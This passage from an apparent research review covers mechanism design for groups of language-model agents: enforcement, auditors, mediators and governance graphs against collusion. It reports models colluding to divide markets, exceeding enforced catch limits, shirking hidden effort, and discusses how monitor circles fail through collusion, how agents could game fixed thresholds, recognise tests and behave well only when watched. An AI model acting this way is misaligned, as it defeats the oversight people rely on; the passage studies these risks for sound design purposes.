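An earlier study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), found similar contrasts under a single set of rules. In each round, seven agents chose whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. In the human experiment on which the game was based, people contributed an average of 18.3 out of 20 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4. Although Llama contributed about as much as people did, it relied almost entirely on rewards, whereas people punished more than they rewarded. These models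 are now old, and GPT-5.4's cooperation rate is a reason not to assume that better reasoning always leads to less cooperation.

The ranking of institutions can also change when the model changes, as Fei and colleagues found with their historical workflows. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests of three ways to prevent failures such as bank runs. All three improved the average outcome across seven models, but a measure that helped one model a lot could fail to help another or even harm it. With only five runs per combination, some of these differences may be due to chance.

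Whether a form works also depends on what the designer needs from it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two models in an auction where honest bidding is the best strategy. Both reached the efficient outcome in all 30 trials, but the winning bid was honest every time with one model and only once with the other. The second model's bids would satisfy a designer who only wants the right bidder to win, but not one who also wants to learn how much the bidders value the item. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that results were closer to the designer's intent under rules that make honesty the best strategy, although how often agents were honest depended on the model.

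Game forms that leave less to the agents' judgement may be easier to carry over to a new model. In *Artificial Institutions* (2026), agents traded in several kinds of market. In a call market, agents submit bids and asks, and a fixed rule matches buyers with sellers. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and Gemini all achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible gains from trade there, and Claude Sonnet achieved a smaller share, but still most of them. Results varied more between models in decentralised markets, where agents have to find their own trades. A designer who expects to replace the model therefore has reason to prefer a call market, even if another market does slightly better with the current model.

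## What makes the agents play the game that was designed?

The calculations so far assume that agents choose only among the moves the designer listed, see only what the designer meant them to see, and get the outcome the designer attached to their moves. Something has to make this true, such as software, another party or the law. Otherwise the agents are playing a different game, and the results for the designed one may not apply.

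### Legal moves, illegal moves and the "true game"

Hurwicz's Nobel lecture is about this problem. He called the strategies that the rules allow "legal" and everything else a player could do "illegal". The "true game" that the players are in includes both kinds, although the designer wants them to use only the legal ones.

Hurwicz disagreed with economists who say that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself because no player gains by deviating alone. The definition of equilibrium compares a player's strategy only with other legal ones, so the player may still do better with an illegal one. It also assumes that someone will deliver the outcome. A pension law, for example, needs money and staff who can check claims. Hurwicz considered enforcement successful when illegal strategies are less attractive than legal ones. He thought it too strict to require this whatever the other players do, because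 someone who normally obeys the law may lose by obeying it when everyone else is breaking it.

In the example of the worker and the checker, one illegal move can undo the design. The worker-first form gives the worker 2 and the checker 4 because the checker can see the worker's effort. But suppose the checker sees only a record that the worker writes, and the worker can record sloppy work as careful. The checker then can't tell the two apart, so the two decision points that the designer had separated are back in one information set. The game is again the simultaneous form, where half the work is sloppy and the checker gets 2.

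### Adding an enforcer

The designer could add an auditor, who examines 30 per cent of the records after the work is in use and takes 4 from the worker for each false one. If the checker trusts the record, the worker's average payoffs are:

| Auditor | Careful work | Sloppy work with a forged record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 |
| Honest | 2 | 3 − 0.3 · 4 = 1.8 |
| Accepts a bribe of 3 to stay silent | 2 | 3 − 0.3 · 3 = 2.1 |

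An honest auditor restores the intended result, but the auditor is now a player. Suppose the effort of each audit lowers its payoff by 0.2. If every worker is careful, the auditor never finds anything and would rather stop auditing. The designer could pay it 2 for each false record it finds. Audits are then worth the effort only if at least one record in ten is false, so the reward can't eliminate forgery completely.

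The reward also leaves room for bribes. A worker who has been caught would pay up to 4 to avoid the fine, and the auditor would accept anything above 2. With a bribe of 3, forgery is profitable again. Raising the reward to 4 prevents such bribes, but then the auditor earns 4 by falsely accusing a careful worker. So someone has to check the auditor, and that party's information, powers and pay become part of the game form.

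This is the Roman poet Juvenal's question, who will guard the guardians, from which Hurwicz took his title. An endless chain of guardians is impossible, but he gave several ways to end it:

- A physical device can do the work, such as a car-park exit that slashes the tyres of anyone who uses it without permission.
- Some guardians have ethical standards that rule out corruption. Hurwicz called them intervenors.
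- Voters can remove officials who fail to supervise their subordinates.
- Ambition can help. In his example, senior officials advanced their careers by exposing a chain of bribery.
- Guards can watch one another in a circle, with the first guard watching the last.

A circle of AI monitors would be cheap to build, but it works only if each monitor catches the failures of the one it watches. Copies of one model may miss the same failures or collude. A person overseeing the circle has a role like that of Hurwicz's voters, and needs enough information to notice when the monitors fail and enough power to replace them.

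### What can bind an AI agent?

Software permissions can make a forbidden act impossible. If a program can't send a payment without approval, nobody has to punish it for trying. The designer must control every route to the forbidden act and define the act precisely enough for code to block it. Agents may also shift their misbehaviour to something the code doesn't cover. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026), language models fished from a shared pond under contracts that they negotiated and a program enforced. Models told to be selfish still tried to exceed the catch limit in 28.2 per cent of rounds, but the program could cut those catches back to the limit. In other games, where the program could detect whether agents cooperated but not how hard they worked, selfish agents often cooperated with little effort.

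A third party can hold a payment until a job is done, which protects both sides if it can judge the work and they trust it with the money. A third party can also act for the players. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player can delegate their move to a mediator, which cooperates if both delegate and defects if only one does. If the other player delegates, a player gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 otherwise.

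If two players can delegate their moves to a mediator but both stay out and defect, neither gains by delegating alone, so that is an equilibrium too. *CoopEval* (2026) asks language models to design such mediators for themselves and choose one by vote. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) points out that mediators produce poor results out of equilibrium if they punish players who don't delegate. It proposes a mediator that tries to improve results for those who delegate without making any of them worse off. Any such mediator needs the power to make its moves binding.

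Monitoring with sanctions leaves the forbidden move available but makes it unprofitable. If p is the probability of a sanction and S its size, a sufficient condition is

p · S ≥ the gain from breaking the rule

The designer has to detect a violation, attribute it to the right agent and impose a loss the agent cares about. An agent that can easily return under a new name has little to lose, however large the official fine.

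The law acts on the people and companies behind an agent, so it works only if evidence links them to the act and they have enough control over the agent to prevent a repetition. These conditions can be hard to meet in competition law, because pricing programs can arrive at similar high prices without anything that looks like an agreement. Law can also be combined with software, as in the Ricardian contract, where a program carries out a written agreement as well as it can and a court settles disputes by the text. Huang and colleagues borrowed from this approach but did not measure how faithfully the programs followed the models' agreements.

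### Institutional AI and the governance graph

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose building monitoring and sanctions into the software around a group of agents. Their main tool is a governance graph. Each node is a status an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. Each arrow is a permitted change of status, with its trigger and consequences. A public file, the manifest, contains the rules. One program, the Oracle, looks for violations in public data, and another, the Controller, changes the agents' status and imposes the sanctions. A permanent log records each step.

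The proposal uses Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom's distinction between norms and rules. A norm specifies who must do what and when, and a rule also specifies the consequence of not complying. A prompt that forbids collusion is only a norm, so it belongs to a behavioural constitution. The graph changes the game form, because fines alter the outcomes and suspensions remove moves. Pierucci and colleagues describe choosing the graph as a large search problem. Four standings allow 16 arrows, including those from a standing to itself, so there are 65,536 possible graphs even before the size of any fine is set.

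In a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested one graph on collusion. Two language models run firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce of two products, and prices fall as total output rises (Cournot competition). The models can't send each other messages, but they see past prices, quantities and market shares.

The experiment replicates an earlier one in which each firm could make a different product more cheaply. With that study's demand and costs, each firm earns about 1,444 per round if both compete, and 1,800 if each makes only its cheaper product. Dividing the market this way therefore earns each firm 356 more per round. The fines were 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit. By the condition above, the lowest fine deters market division if the chance of a fine is at least 56 per cent, and the highest if it is at least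 20 per cent.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues screened a small set of candidate institutions and fixed one before collecting new runs. They compared this institution with no governance and with a prompt that prohibited colluding, dividing markets and restricting output. Each condition had 90 runs across six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | No governance | Rules only in the prompt | Enforced rules |
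|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The enforced rules lowered the average score in all six pairings. The prompt had little effect overall, and when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, the score was higher with the prompt (3.60) than without it (2.93).

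It's less clear why the enforced rules worked. Every round, firms under these rules received a notice of their standing, which could include advice to diversify across products and a count of their progress towards recovery. The prompt-only firms got the same text every round. Some of the improvement may come from the advice and feedback rather than the fines. A fourth condition, with the same notices but no fines, would separate their effects.

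The threat of fines also didn't make most firms comply from the start. The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. If deterrence had worked as in the theory, fines would have been rare.

The collusion score can miss collusion because it measures only how far firms specialise and how concentrated each market is, both of which the Oracle also monitors. If each firm makes 30 units of each product, with the same demand and costs, the price is 70 instead of 63 and each firm earns 1,500 instead of 1,444. The firms are restricting output at their customers' expense, yet their collusion score is 0. The Oracle has another check, for firms whose outputs stay too similar, that might catch this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds, and that two firms in a simple market are a narrow test.

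### Mediating the choice of agent

The graph governs agents already deployed. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that a mediator should intervene earlier, when people choose which agents to use. They treat this choice as a game of its own because an agent's performance depends on which agents other people deploy.

In their example, two parties choose agents to negotiate a contract, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices. In equilibrium, both choose cheap models, the second party adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. Strong models without the tool would have given them 3.91 and 4.23, respectively. If a platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, and the payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. The ban raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47, although the second party loses slightly.

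A mediator can also pay for certain choices, recommend a combination of agents, or control what the parties learn. Madmon and Tennenholtz calculated what two of these interventions would do in a bargaining game, using existing data on how 13 models had performed against one another:

- Limiting both sides to models from Google's Gemini family, except Gemini 1.5 Flash, raises total welfare by about 11 per cent.
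- Recommending pairs of models, with vouchers if both sides follow the recommendation, raises it by about 30 per cent. Counting the vouchers as a cost leaves a gain of about 20 per cent.

The exception in the first case matters because leaving Gemini 1.5 Flash on the list creates a second equilibrium, in which both sides choose it and welfare is lower than with no mediator. The mediator therefore needs accurate payoffs for each combination of models, and these payoffs change with every release. The case study is a calculation, so it doesn't show whether real companies would follow the recommendations.

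Madmon and Tennenholtz discuss two objections to mediation. The first is that markets may correct themselves, while intervention can discourage innovation. They reply that mediation isn't always needed and that research should establish when it is. The second is that mediation redistributes gains and can hurt outsiders, such as the makers of a banned tool. They suggest requiring that nobody lose, penalising large losses, or including the outsiders as players. The ban in their own example would fail the requirement that nobody lose.

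Hurwicz's question of who guards the guardians applies to a platform that recommends models, since it may also sell them and can use its position to favour its own. The platform also has to verify that people deploy the agents they declared, because someone could secretly keep a banned tool, which is an illegal move in Hurwicz's "true game".

### When information sets leak

Designers often rely on agents not knowing something, but an agent's actual information sets depend on everything it can observe or infer. Unrealistic details may reveal that a scenario is a test, and shared files or the timing of actions may reveal what another agent has done. In a market, firms can signal to each other through prices and quantities even if they have no other way to communicate.

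Even an imperfect hint can make a design fail. Suppose that, under the public inspection rate of one in three, the worker gets a hint about whether the checker will inspect a job, and the hint is right 80 per cent of the time. When the hint is that the checker won't inspect, the chance of inspection is only 11 per cent, so the worker is sloppy. This happens in 60 per cent of jobs, and the checker's payoff falls from 3.67 to 1.4. Inspecting two jobs in three would restore careful work and give the checker 3.33. If the hint were right no more than two-thirds of the time, inspecting one job in two would be enough.

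The same applies to tests that depend on an agent not recognising them, including the repeated tests with imperfect recall. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 benchmark that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite, models could distinguish some tests from real use. Better reasoning probably makes it easier to use the clues that give a test away, so this result matters for newer models too. It doesn't show how often models behave differently when they recognise a test. A designer can check whether tests are recognisable by showing a separate model what the agent sees and asking it to pick them out. If it succeeds, the agent may be able to as well.

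Isolation can fail in the same way. If supposedly isolated agents find a way to exchange messages or files, a model in which they can't communicate describes the wrong game.

### Can rules make up for badly aligned agents?

Huang and colleagues argue that rules alone are not enough, because no contract can distinguish every situation that calls for different behaviour. They prove that self-interested agents fall short of the best total payoff, while agents that care enough about one another can reach it. The proof assumes that under every available mechanism there are some situations where no best outcome is an equilibrium. The shortfall follows almost directly from this assumption, so the argument depends on how common such situations are. Huang and colleagues accept that the result doesn't hold if contracts can cover everything relevant.

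They also tested the idea on five language models, using Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios in which a contract could specify cooperation but not effort. Some agents were told to maximise their own payoff, some were told to maximise the group's, and some were given neither instruction. The table gives their efficiency in reaching the highest total payoff, in per cent.

| Contract | Selfish instruction | Neither instruction | Prosocial instruction |
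|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Agreed but not enforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Enforced by a program | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

Enforcement helped selfish agents, but they still did far worse than the others. For agents with neither instruction, an unenforced contract worked about as well as an enforced one. This qualifies the result of the market experiment, where rules in a prompt had little effect. The firms in that experiment were told to maximise profit and were given their rules, while these agents had no such instruction and negotiated their own. Either difference could explain why the results differed.

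Enforcement can also keep agents following a bad rule. In the fishing simulation, models often set the catch limit too low. When the fish stock grew at a fixed rate, groups with enforced contracts earned less than groups with no contract, and they renegotiated in only 12.2 per cent of the rounds in which their contract was inefficient.

The near-perfect results for prosocial agents mainly show that these models follow an instruction to help the group. Pierucci and colleagues doubt that designers can count on this. They argue that capable agents may develop their own goals and behave well only while being tested, which makes signs of good values "cheap to fake and impossible to verify". An institution needs to judge only agents' observable behavior. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can ruin a cooperative group. They suggest that agents might inspect one another's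 code before working together, but finding a prosocial instruction in a prompt wouldn't show whether the model will follow it.

Pierucci and colleagues also claim that institutions are easier to verify than agents, because a designer has to check the rules only once, however many agents join. They require the sanction to exceed what any agent could gain by breaking the rules on its own. But a group of agents that colludes may gain more than its members could separately. Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, so adding agents can create new ways to profit from breaking the rules.

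Hidden effort is harder for this approach to handle, because no sanction can depend on something that nobody observes. The designer can try to make the effort visible or reward results that depend on it. If neither is possible, the outcome depends on what the agents want, which the designer may have no reliable way to check.
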